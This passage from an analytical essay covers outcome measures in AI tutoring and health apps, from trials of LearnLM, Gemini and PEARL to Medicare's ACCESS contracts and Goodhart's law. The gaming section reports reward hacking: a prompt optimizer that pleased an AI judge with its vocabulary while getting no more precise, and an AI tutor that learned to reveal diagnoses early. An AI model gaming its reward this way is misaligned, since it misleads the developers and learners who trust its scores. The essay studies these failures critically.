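Human tutors beat the hints by 26 percentage points on the retry, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit. Most of their apparent advantage came from helping students through the current question. LearnLM's lead over human tutors grew from 1.8 points on the retry to 5.5 on the next unit, although the plausible range for the larger figure is −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better than human tutors on the next unit.

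The trial tested LearnLM under the supervision of tutors, who approved 76% of its drafts with at most a character or two changed. Their most common reason for editing, given for 44% of edits, was to adjust the pace so that students didn't get exasperated. One tutor said LearnLM would keep asking students to explain answers they had already got right when they just wanted to leave. An AI tutor trained only on later test results might have the same fault, and students who left would learn nothing more from it.

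*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone that tested AI in ordinary lessons. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini app that gives questions and hints more often than solutions. For eight weeks, teachers in those classrooms were to build half of their mathematics lessons around it. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a discussion. An outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

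Students in the Gemini classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. This estimate covers the 1,423 students who took both tests and adjusts for their starting scores.

In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's public account of the trial, Ghahramani (2026) describes the gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This is less impressive than it sounds because the conversion implies that students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. The comparison classrooms made almost no measurable progress during the term. Ghahramani also compares the 69% of students who reached the 12-hour usage target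 with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software, but the students in the trial used Gemini in scheduled lessons with a teacher in the room.

The trial can't isolate the chatbot's effect. Students in the Gemini classrooms also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure, and teachers said the students rushed to class. This comparison is right for a school deciding whether to adopt the whole package, but not for a developer who wants to know whether Gemini's way of asking questions caused the gain.

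A trial of ChatGPT's study mode has a similar limitation. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode, which guides students through a problem and checks their understanding. The others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, their results were not distinguishable from the other group's, and OpenAI says technical problems had reduced some students' study time. No group used ChatGPT in its normal mode, so the trial can't show whether the guided style caused the better result.

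Other studies suggest that style often matters, but not always. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 experiments, other than their own, in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They also found six experiments that steered some students toward using the same tool as a tutor, including Bastani's trial in Turkey. In four of them, the steering raised later scores. In another, students learned no more from a carefully structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

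### Who gains

The gain from Gemini in Sierra Leone varied widely among students. It was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. The researchers' estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one below. Eighth graders gained about 0.35, while seventh graders with Gemini finished slightly behind those without it. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade seven, so the result for that grade is less certain than the overall result.

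*Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges that the strongest students benefited most, though it aims to give the most help to those who start behind. The researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation limit how much these students benefit. Their data do not support the reading explanation, since students' initial reading scores did not predict how much they gained.

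A developer who trains an AI tutor on the average score is giving every student's gains equal weight, perhaps without noticing. If one version of the tutor raises every student's score by 0.2, and another raises the stronger half by 0.5 and the weaker half by nothing, the second produces the higher average. A school mainly concerned about failing students would choose the first. The developer could give weaker students' gains more weight in the reward, but test results can't determine how much more.

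### Who chooses the yardstick

OpenAI instead concluded from its mixed results that exams are too narrow a measure. It argues that a test after a short period of study can't show whether the gains last, or whether improving recall weakens persistence, motivation or creative problem solving. The evidence from practice sessions makes this a reasonable concern. Success on a retry can be a poor guide to how students will do on a test the following week, so that test may also be a poor guide to how they will do the following year. Schools also differ in what they want from education, and a single exam score can't reflect those differences.

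OpenAI has developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. Automated classifiers search students' conversations, with identifying details removed, for moments when learning might be happening. Other programs grade those moments on whether the student achieved the objective and whether the model taught well. A third set tracks changes in each student's persistence, planning and independence over time. Students also take established tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory from outside providers, and schools can add exam scores. OpenAI wants to use the results to improve its models, so these measures could become training targets as well as research tools.

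A commentator on Durham University's page *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* objects that a company invites doubts about its measure and its motives when it has to invent the measure to show that its product works. The objection has some force because OpenAI announced the suite alongside a trial in which an exam, the ordinary measure, had shown a clear gain in only one of two subjects. The suite is also becoming part of how OpenAI sells its products. OpenAI (2026) says that its agreements with national governments begin as research partnerships that use the suite. A ministry in such a partnership will rely partly on OpenAI's own method to judge whether ChatGPT is helping its students.

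The objection applies much more to some parts of the suite than to others. OpenAI can't easily influence an outside memory test or a national exam, but it has far more control over a program that uses chats on its own product to classify students as persistent or not. Such a program also misses students who close the laptop and work the problem out on paper. Having many measures also makes it easier to find one that improved, so it matters a great deal whether researchers say beforehand which ones will count. The team in Sierra Leone registered its plan in advance, so when it dropped an analysis of five areas of mathematics, it had to explain that the test had too few questions on each, and readers can judge that explanation.

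Broader measures are also more intrusive. Maya asked for help with an exam, and she may not want a company to assess her persistence, let alone try to increase it.

The first large test of the suite is in Estonia, in a national program called AI Leap. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomized trial with roughly 20,000 upper-secondary students. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the researchers are combining chat logs with standardized tests and tracking motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings, and ARY News's *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reported that the first were due later in 2026. Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching* says Estonia is already expanding the program across general and vocational education in the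 2026/27 school year. If OpenAI's programs detect more persistence but the standardized tests show no gain, the verdict on ChatGPT will depend on which measure the researchers chose as the main one before seeing the data.

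## Health as a target

Developers of health software can target measures that doctors used long before apps existed. A blood pressure reading takes a minute, and a wristband counts steps all day. But the measures that are easiest to collect are also the furthest from what patients hope to gain from being healthy.

### From steps to survival

The usual measures of health fall into three levels. The lowest is conduct, such as the number of steps a person walks or how closely they follow an agreed treatment (adherence). Insurers and researchers often count adherence as the share of days covered by medication. The middle level is surrogate endpoints, which are quick or cheap medical measures that stand in for a result patients care about. Blood pressure and blood sugar are the most familiar. The highest level is the results themselves, such as living longer, avoiding a stroke, or climbing the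 stairs without pain.

An app for Tom, who would rather skip his blood pressure pills, could aim to get him to refill his prescription, take the pills, lower his blood pressure or stay healthy. Each of these can improve without the next. Pharmacy records may show that he has enough pills for 90% of days, even if he leaves them in a drawer. If he takes them, his blood pressure may stay high because the dose is too low. If his blood pressure falls, he may still have a stroke, since treatment lowers the risk without removing it. The pills may also make him dizzy enough to fall and break a hip.

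Developers rarely target strokes and deaths directly because they are rare and come late. Suppose that 2% of people like Tom have a stroke in a given year, and that a good app would cut this to 1.5%. Among 1,000 users, that is 15 strokes instead of 20, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A developer can measure every user's blood pressure within weeks, but then has to assume that whatever lowers it also prevents strokes.

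### When blood sugar fell and deaths rose

A diabetes trial, ACCORD, shows how such an assumption can fail. Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. As *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* explains, the ACCORD researchers expected that lowering HbA1c below 6% would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than ordinary treatment. They enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes, whose average age was 62 and about a third of whom had already had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. They randomly assigned half the patients to a target HbA1c below 6% and the rest to a target of 7.0 to 7.9%.

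The surrogate improved as planned, reaching 6.4% in the intensive group against 7.5% in the standard group. But the researchers stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, well before the planned end, because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other. These deaths were roughly 5% and 4% of the two groups, a difference of one death for every hundred patients. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* reports a 22% increase in the risk of death, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 46%. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted together, were 10% less frequent in the intensive group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

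Nobody has settled why more patients died. Intensive treatment caused far more episodes of severe hypoglycemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that the person needs help, and it made large weight gains more common. Yet NEJM Journal Watch reports that hypoglycemia accounted for few of the deaths. According to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, later analyses found that a starting HbA1c above 8.5%, nerve damage and a history of taking aspirin each predicted death. A re-analysis that adjusted for patients whose treatment changed during the trial, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, concludes that intensive treatment lowered mortality. That adjustment depends on assumptions about why patients' treatment changed, whereas the comparison of 257 deaths with 203 relies only on random assignment.

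Another trial, ADVANCE, brought its patients to the same HbA1c without the extra deaths. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* sets the two side by side:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 |
| Median HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| HbA1c at the end, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% |
| Patients with severe hypoglycemia, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% |
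| Deaths with intensive treatment | 22% more | 7% fewer (not statistically significant) |

An HbA1c reading of 6.4% therefore doesn't show whether the treatment that produced it was dangerous. The ACCORD patients started with higher HbA1c than those in the other trial, and the two trials used different treatments on different people. A surrogate is a safe target only if the treatment affects patients mainly through that surrogate. ACCORD's treatment also affected patients in ways that HbA1c doesn't measure.

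Despite the trial's result, blood sugar can still be a useful target. In an earlier British trial, UKPDS, strict control in newly diagnosed patients reduced damage to small blood vessels, the kind that harms the eyes and kidneys. Blood pressure has the same problem as blood sugar. *Significantly Increased Risk of All-Cause Mortality Among Type 2 Diabetes Patients* reports that the ACCORD researchers also tested intensive control of blood pressure and cholesterol, and that neither reduced cardiovascular disease. But they compared intensive control with standard treatment in people with diabetes, so Tom can't conclude that his pills are useless.

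An AI system rewarded for lowering HbA1c would have chosen ACCORD's intensive treatment over the standard one. AI systems can already improve blood sugar control quickly. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a 2023 trial by Nayak and colleagues in which a conversational AI adjusted the insulin doses of people with type 2 diabetes. The AI found the best dose in 15 days, while ordinary care took more than 56. Blood sugar came under control in 81.3% of the patients using the AI, compared with 25.0% of those receiving ordinary care, and the AI group also reported less distress. The trial had only 32 participants, which was enough to show a large change in blood sugar but too few to detect one extra death per hundred patients.

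### Learning which message to send

Most health apps try to change what people do by sending them messages. An early example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests walking at suitable moments. Klasnja and colleagues tested it by having the app decide at random, several times a day, whether to send a suggestion. They could then compare a person's steps after a suggestion with the same person's steps when none came. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write that the suggestions raised step counts immediately, but the gains shrank as people got used to them.

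Later developers hoped that a program could learn which message would work for each person, and when. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of this idea, a trial called PEARL that Google ran among Fitbit users. The program sent one message a day, and its design had the three standard parts of reinforcement learning.

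The state is what the program knows about the user that day. It includes age, past walking, the day of the week, answers to a survey about what stops them from exercising, and any thumbs up or down on recent messages. The action is the choice of message. There were six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and two delivery times, 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which makes 12 options. The reward is the relative change in steps over the next 24 hours:

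reward = (steps after the message − usual steps) / usual steps

The program's reward is the number of extra steps a person walks after a message, divided by their usual steps. The program calculates usual steps from the month before the trial, separately for weekdays and weekends. If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500 after a message, the program receives a reward of 0.10. The same 500 extra steps from someone who usually walks 2,500 give a reward of 0.20. The designers therefore gave more weight to each extra step by the least active people. That may be a sensible priority, but rewarding total steps would have trained a different program.

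Each week, the program pooled everyone's results and updated its predictions of the reward for each option. It reweighted past results so that messages it had sent often would not dominate. Each day, it sent either the message with the highest predicted reward or a random one to keep learning. Lee and colleagues set the balance at 0.7 or 0.8, but their description is inconsistent about whether this was the share of recommended or random messages. If most were random, the trial's results understate what the learned choices could achieve.

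The researchers enrolled 13,463 adults who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They randomly assigned them to these learned messages, to random messages, to messages that a fixed rule chose from each person's survey answers, or to none. The final analysis covered 7,711 people. It left out those who withdrew, recorded too few days of walking or turned out to be ineligible. The learned messages had these effects on daily steps:

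| Learned messages compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 (not statistically significant) |
| Messages from the survey rule | +238 | +135 (not statistically significant) |

Lee and colleagues had named four comparisons in the second month as the main test, and none showed a significant difference. The significant gain of 210 steps over no messages came from a different comparison. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that learned messages helped a little, and much weaker evidence that the learning was still adding anything by the second month. Two hundred steps is about two minutes of walking. Lee and colleagues point to studies in which people who walk slightly more have less heart disease and live longer, but this may partly reflect that healthier people find it easier to walk, and PEARL did not measure whether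 participants' health improved.

The group without messages also shows why such studies need a comparison group. Its members walked 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial, perhaps because spring was coming or because people who join a fitness study are ready to move more. Users with learned messages walked 676 more. A company that only compared its users' steps before and after would have credited its messages with all 676, although the group without messages had more than half that increase.

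In that group, 48.9% of those who answered the survey said they would recommend the messages to friends or family starting on a fitness journey, even though they had never received any. They may have been thinking of Fitbit's ordinary reminders, which every group continued to get. Among people who received learned messages, the figure was 77.6%. A company that surveyed only those people would have learned little about how much of their approval was due to the messages.

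### The cost of one more message

PEARL's reward covered a single day, so it did not penalize the program for annoying people. Suppose a message at a bad moment would add 50 steps today, with a 2% chance that the user permanently switches off notifications. If later messages would have added 5,000 steps in all, the expected loss is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 steps. That is twice the gain, but a program that counts only today's steps would still send the message. Lee and colleagues suspect that the one-day reward helps explain why the effect faded, and they suggest adding retention to the reward. However, there was little sign that the messages drove people away, since withdrawals were highest in the group that received none.

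*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to take into account the harm of tiring the user. In ADAPT, a nine-month trial due to start in fall 2026, 75 people will use the program through the HeartSteps app. Twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, it will decide whether to suggest some physical activity.

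The researchers describe two ways suggestions can affect a person. A suggestion can get the person moving, and they feel better about being active by the end of the week. But if suggestions come too often or at bad times, the person begins to find the app less useful. Signs of this include opening the app less, leaving the wristband off and skipping surveys. The damage to how they feel about exercise appears at least a week later than the benefit, so a program that measured only the current week's effects would miss it.

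To count later weeks, the program judges its last decision of the week against this target:

R + γ × (the best total it expects from next week onward)

Here R is the estimated score at the end of the week, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later weeks matter. With γ at 0, the program would maximize the current week's score regardless of any future irritation. It is harder to work out how much each of the 12 decisions contributed to the single weekly score. One version of the program does this using quicker signs, such as steps in the four hours after each decision. Liu and colleagues compare such versions on simulated users modeled on an earlier trial, so they don't yet know how well any of them will work on people.

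The program's most unusual feature is its reward, a score from a weekly questionnaire about how being active feels, chosen because people who enjoy exercise tend to continue with it. The program tries to make exercise feel better so that people do more of it, whereas most apps try to change behavior first. The risk is that people come to feel better about exercise without doing more of it. Participants will also be able to pause the suggestions.

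Better wording may not keep the effects from fading. In a 30-day study with 54 active participants, Song and colleagues compared ways of choosing and writing daily exercise messages. Participants rated messages written by a language model well above standard ones, but there was little evidence of any lasting change in motivation.

Another approach is to make the program target measures of health. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used step counts and medical records from 205 people to learn which patterns of walking over 90 days went with better blood sugar, weight and blood pressure. Its advice is mostly to walk more and to spread the walking more evenly. But the researchers only observed what people chose to do. People who walk steadily for three months may also eat better or already be healthier,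 so the same walking pattern may help others less.

### A year with an automated coach

The strongest trial of a fully automated health coach measured weight and blood sugar as well as activity. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025) enrolled 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). They randomly referred half to an app called Sweetch and half to a yearlong remote program with human coaches.

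The app uses data on a person's activity, sleep, location, calendar and weight to guess what obstacles they face, such as a crowded schedule, and chooses a message to suit. Its learning program checks whether the person acted on the message and adjusts the next ones. According to Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, users can turn notifications on or off but cannot change how often or when they arrive.

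A participant counted as a success after 12 months if their HbA1c had stayed below 6.5%, the usual threshold for diabetes, and they had done at least one of the following:

- lost at least 5% of their weight
- lost at least 4% and averaged 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

In the app group, 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-led group. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app no worse if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. That margin is generous, since it would accept an app with little more than half the success rate of human coaching. The data ruled out a shortfall of more than about 8 points.

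More people started the app than the human-led program (93.4% against 82.7%), and more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%). The review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* notes that this higher engagement did not bring better clinical outcomes. Slightly fewer people in the app group lost 5% of their weight (16.9% against 20.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. A company that judged the two programs by completion would have concluded that the app was better.

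The trial had no group without a program, so it can't show how much either program helped. Ordinary variation between tests could produce a 0.2-point fall in HbA1c in some people. Older research gives reason to think that both programs help. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) cites a finding that people who complete a human-led program are 58% less likely to develop diabetes. It is plausible but unproven that the app has a similar effect, because this assumes that today's remote programs work as well as the original and that the app matches them at preventing diabetes, as it did on the one-year measures.

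Matching a human coach may also be the wrong standard for a patient. The trial excluded people taking GLP-1 drugs, newer medicines that lower weight and blood sugar. A physician commenting on the trial for a journal-rating service thought these drugs would probably work appreciably better than either program. The app's advantage is that it is available at any hour and needs no coaches, who are in short supply.

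### Whose health gets the effort

Many programs combine software with a few human coaches, and someone has to decide who gets the coaches' time. Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, studied this with 679 people who smoked or vaped daily. In up to five sessions, a chatbot called Kai gave them small tasks to prepare for quitting, such as listing their reasons. Between sessions, each person had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach. At the next session, Kai asked how much effort they had put into the task, on a scale from 0 to 10.

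People who had previously received a coach's message put in slightly more effort. The researchers then trained a reinforcement learning model on the data, with effort as the reward, and simulated many sessions. Average effort settled at 6.32 if nobody received messages, 6.97 if everyone always did, and 7.08 if the model chose who got one. The model did best by withholding messages from some people who already thought preparation very important but had little confidence in themselves or did not much like human feedback.

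All of this is near the bottom of the ladder. Albers and colleagues measured how much effort people said they put into preparing to quit, and did not study whether anyone quit.

When coaches could reach only about 35% of people, the model favored those whose effort would rise the most, who were often already doing well and eager for feedback. Albers and colleagues therefore call even this "standard" benefit-maximizing model value-laden. It favored these people because it added up effort across people and counted every point equally, not because anyone had instructed it to. Training a tutor on average scores can favor the strongest students in much the same way.

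In a final questionnaire, 449 of the smokers gave more weight than the model did to people who had waited longest for feedback and to those who would do least without it. One wrote that those in most need should come first, but that everyone should get feedback at least once. The researchers show that a designer can build such priorities into the reward, for example by weighting expected benefit at 0.8 and youth at 0.2, though they don't recommend particular weights.

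No choice of weights satisfies everyone, because the aims conflict. The people who were struggling most often did not want a coach's message. Sending them more messages helps them but disregards their wishes, and otherwise the help goes to people who need it less. Albers and colleagues suggest that a team from several disciplines should choose the weights and explain them. These results come from simulations, and the participants were paid volunteers, so a real program would still have to divide its coaches' time but might face different conflicts.

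### Paying for results

Medicare's ACCESS program puts outcome targets into a payment contract. Medicare usually pays for activities, such as an appointment or a device. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, who help run the federal office behind the program, argue that this has held back apps and connected devices, because they don't fit a list of billable activities. ACCESS instead makes full payment depend on patients' results. The program began in July 2026 with four tracks, which CMS describes as follows:

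| Track | Conditions | What has to improve or be under control |
|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, obesity, prediabetes | Blood pressure, cholesterol and other lipids, weight, HbA1c |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, disease of the arteries | The same four measures |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints | Pain, its interference with life, and function, as the patient reports them |
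| Behavioral health | Depression, anxiety | Symptoms, as the patient reports them |

In the first two tracks, a patient can succeed either by reaching the level that medical guidelines recommend or by improving by a set amount. If Tom enrolled with an upper blood pressure reading of 150 mmHg, a fall to 140 would meet CMS's example of a 10 mmHg reduction, even if his doctor wanted it lower. A fall to 141 would not, although the difference would hardly matter to his health. The share of patients who must succeed rises with each year an organization participates, so an organization that does equally well every year could eventually miss out on full payment. This pressures it to improve its care or to find patients who are easier to treat.

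A fixed goal has an advantage over the rewards used in training, because the organization earns nothing more by lowering a patient's HbA1c past it. The contract therefore gives the organization less reason to use the kind of treatment that ACCORD tested. But the payment measures for the diabetes track don't include severe hypoglycemia. To guard against it, CMS requires each organization to have a physician in charge of quality and can remove organizations that fail its safety standards.

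In the other two tracks, the success of treatment depends on what patients report. People with depression answer a standard questionnaire about symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, and people with chronic pain say how much it hurts and what it stops them from doing. Pain relief is what the patient came for, not a surrogate for it, so these tracks pay for something that matters more directly to patients than a blood pressure reading. The outcome also doesn't conflict with the patient's experience. In the behavioral health track, organizations must also submit a questionnaire on how well patients function in daily life, but their payment depends only on symptoms.

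ACCESS could also produce the evidence that most health apps lack. CMS may randomly assign a small share of people who try to enroll to a control group that keeps ordinary Medicare care. It can then check whether the program improves care or lowers spending overall, not just whether patients reached the targets that organizations had a financial incentive to meet. CMS also plans to publish each organization's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, so that people can compare organizations before signing up.

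CMS announced four more tracks for spring 2027 on September 15, about ten weeks after the launch and before it had those results (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). They cover heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. CMS will also pay for longer care of chronic pain, which it had originally expected organizations to resolve within the first period of treatment.

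## How outcome measures are gamed

Once an outcome measure decides how a system behaves or whether a company gets paid, it becomes worthwhile to raise the measure even by means that help nobody. Goodhart's law describes the effect on the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is broader. It holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

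One of Campbell's examples closely resembles a modern outcome contract. A school program in Texarkana paid companies according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the companies taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. As Goodhart's law predicts, the scores stopped showing what the pupils knew. The teaching also got worse, which is the further effect that Campbell's law predicts. The companies replied that they had agreed to raise scores on that test and had done so.

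### Picking the highest score

High scores mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer builds many versions of a tutor and gives each a score equal to its true benefit plus an error, which comes from things like an easy set of exam questions. Suppose also that benefit and error are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. The developer picks a version that scored 3. Since nothing in this setup distinguishes benefit from error, each accounts on average for half of the score, and the version's expected benefit is 1.5. More generally:

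expected benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

If the error had four times the variance of the benefit, the expected benefit would be 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. In both cases the expected benefit is lower than the score, but choosing the highest-scoring version is still right, because a version that scores 3 is likely to be better than one that scores 2.

That reassurance depends on very large errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. They are more common in a heavier-tailed distribution, so a very high score may be better evidence of a large error than of a large benefit. Suppose a measure is exact except for a flaw that adds 10 points to one version in a thousand, and benefits still follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A version that scores 3 almost certainly has a benefit of 3, but one that scores 10 almost certainly has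 the flaw, and its expected benefit is about zero.

A developer who compares ten versions has a 99% chance of encountering no flawed ones, but one who compares 5,000 will almost certainly choose a flawed version over much better ones. An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because across all versions this measure has a correlation of 0.95 with true benefit, compared with 0.71 for the measure with normal errors.

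Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a similar case for a language model's answers. An imaginary model can give five different answers to a question. The best of them has a true quality of 0.9 and scores 0.8. Another has a quality of only 0.1 but scores a perfect 1, and the model produces it once in 200 attempts. The system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi's numbers give these averages:

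| Answers drawn | Score of the returned answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing among eight answers more than doubles the quality, but choosing among thousands leaves it far below its starting level. The developer would do best to stop at eight, but the score keeps rising after that, so only other evidence of quality could show when to stop. Some flaws in a score don't have this effect. Wahi points out that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing among more answers doesn't lower the quality.

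### Raising the score without the ability

The most direct way to game a test is to change the answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardized tests in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's public elementary classrooms each year. Levitt's examples, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Teacher cheating* (2004), are altering pupils' answer sheets and filling in questions they left blank. To detect cheating, Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms with both unexpected jumps in test scores and suspicious answer patterns.

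Schools had strong incentives to raise scores. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, teachers in Californian schools with large gains could receive up to $25,000 in merit pay, and some other states required whole school staffs to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results. But Jacob and Levitt found that even fairly minor changes in incentives strongly affected how often people cheated. They were especially wary of cutoffs, where a slightly higher score changes the consequences. Medicare's ACCESS targets for blood pressure are cutoffs of this kind.

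An AI system can raise a score without altering any records or improving what the score is meant to measure. Wahi describes a program that repeatedly revised a language model's instructions to improve its marks from an AI judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying the defects it was supposed to explain. Similarly, pupils who coax answers out of a tutor can raise their homework marks without learning more.

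### Choosing whom to count

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York published hospitals' rates from December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Supporters hoped these report cards would help patients find the best surgeons and give the others a reason to improve.

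A surgeon can also lower a published death rate by turning away patients who are likely to die. Suppose that 100 people need an operation. For 80 of them, the risk of dying is 2% if they have it. The other 20 are sicker, and their risk is 10% with the operation and 20% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 3.6 people die on average, and the published rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon refuses the sicker patients, the published rate falls to 2%, but deaths in the whole group rise to 5.6 on average.

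Both states adjusted their rates for how ill the patients were, but this may not remove the incentive to avoid very sick patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons. Doctors notice signs of risk that are never recorded in a database. Weak surgeons have an additional reason to avoid very sick patients if, as seems likely, skill matters most for those patients. And any surgeon may fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average.

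To measure the effect, the researchers needed a group of patients that surgeons could not select. They used elderly heart attack patients, since a heart attack usually puts someone in the hospital regardless of any report card. They also looked at all elderly bypass patients. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994.

After the report cards appeared, surgeons performed more bypass operations but shifted them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially among the sickest patients. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals also gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

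The report cards also improved how patients and hospitals were matched, and earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York. But those studies looked at people who had the operation, so they would have missed harm to anyone surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Their own conclusion covers only the first few years, and they assume that nothing else made heart care in these two states diverge from care elsewhere.

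Providers can game an outcome measure by choosing whom they help. Campbell gives the example of an employment office that judged its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Similarly, a company paid for each patient who improves could advertise mainly to people who already exercise. The best remedy is to count everyone who might have received the treatment, including those who didn't. This also applies to AI tutors such as Khan Academy's, whose main measure leaves out pupils who ask for help again.

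### Choosing when to measure

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor that leads groups of medical students through a patient's case by asking them questions. In early experiments, training emphasized a reward for whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early. Groups then reached it more often, but they lost the chance to examine the evidence and work out the reasoning themselves.

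The tutor benefited because its reward came within the same conversation, when a group that had worked out the diagnosis looked the same as a group that had just heard it. Asking each student to diagnose a similar patient alone a week later would have revealed the difference. A pupil's second try at a question is a weak measure of learning for the same reason.

When a program is judged by improvement, its measured success also depends on the starting measurement. Campbell mentions rumors that some school programs gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would appear to gain more by the end. A health program can inflate its gains by accident. Suppose that upper blood pressure averages 140 among people like Tom, and that readings vary from day to day as much as people's true levels differ from one another. A patient who reads 160 at enrollment then has an expected true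 level of 150, by the same halving as before. Even without treatment, the next reading will also average 150. That fall of 10 mmHg is enough to meet the example CMS gives for ACCESS. Taking several readings at the start would reduce this effect, and an untreated control group would reveal it, because its readings would fall too.

### When the best possible score is absurd

A score can also go wrong when each judgment behind it is sensible. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes an attempt to measure adaptivity, meaning how well a tutor fits its teaching to a particular learner. An AI model read a short description of an invented learner and planned a sequence of five activities. Each activity required five choices, such as how complex the material should be and how much support to give, and each choice had four options. Tables based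 on theories of learning scored each choice from −1 to +1, depending on factors such as how much the learner already knew. The plan's adaptivity score was the average of these 25 scores.

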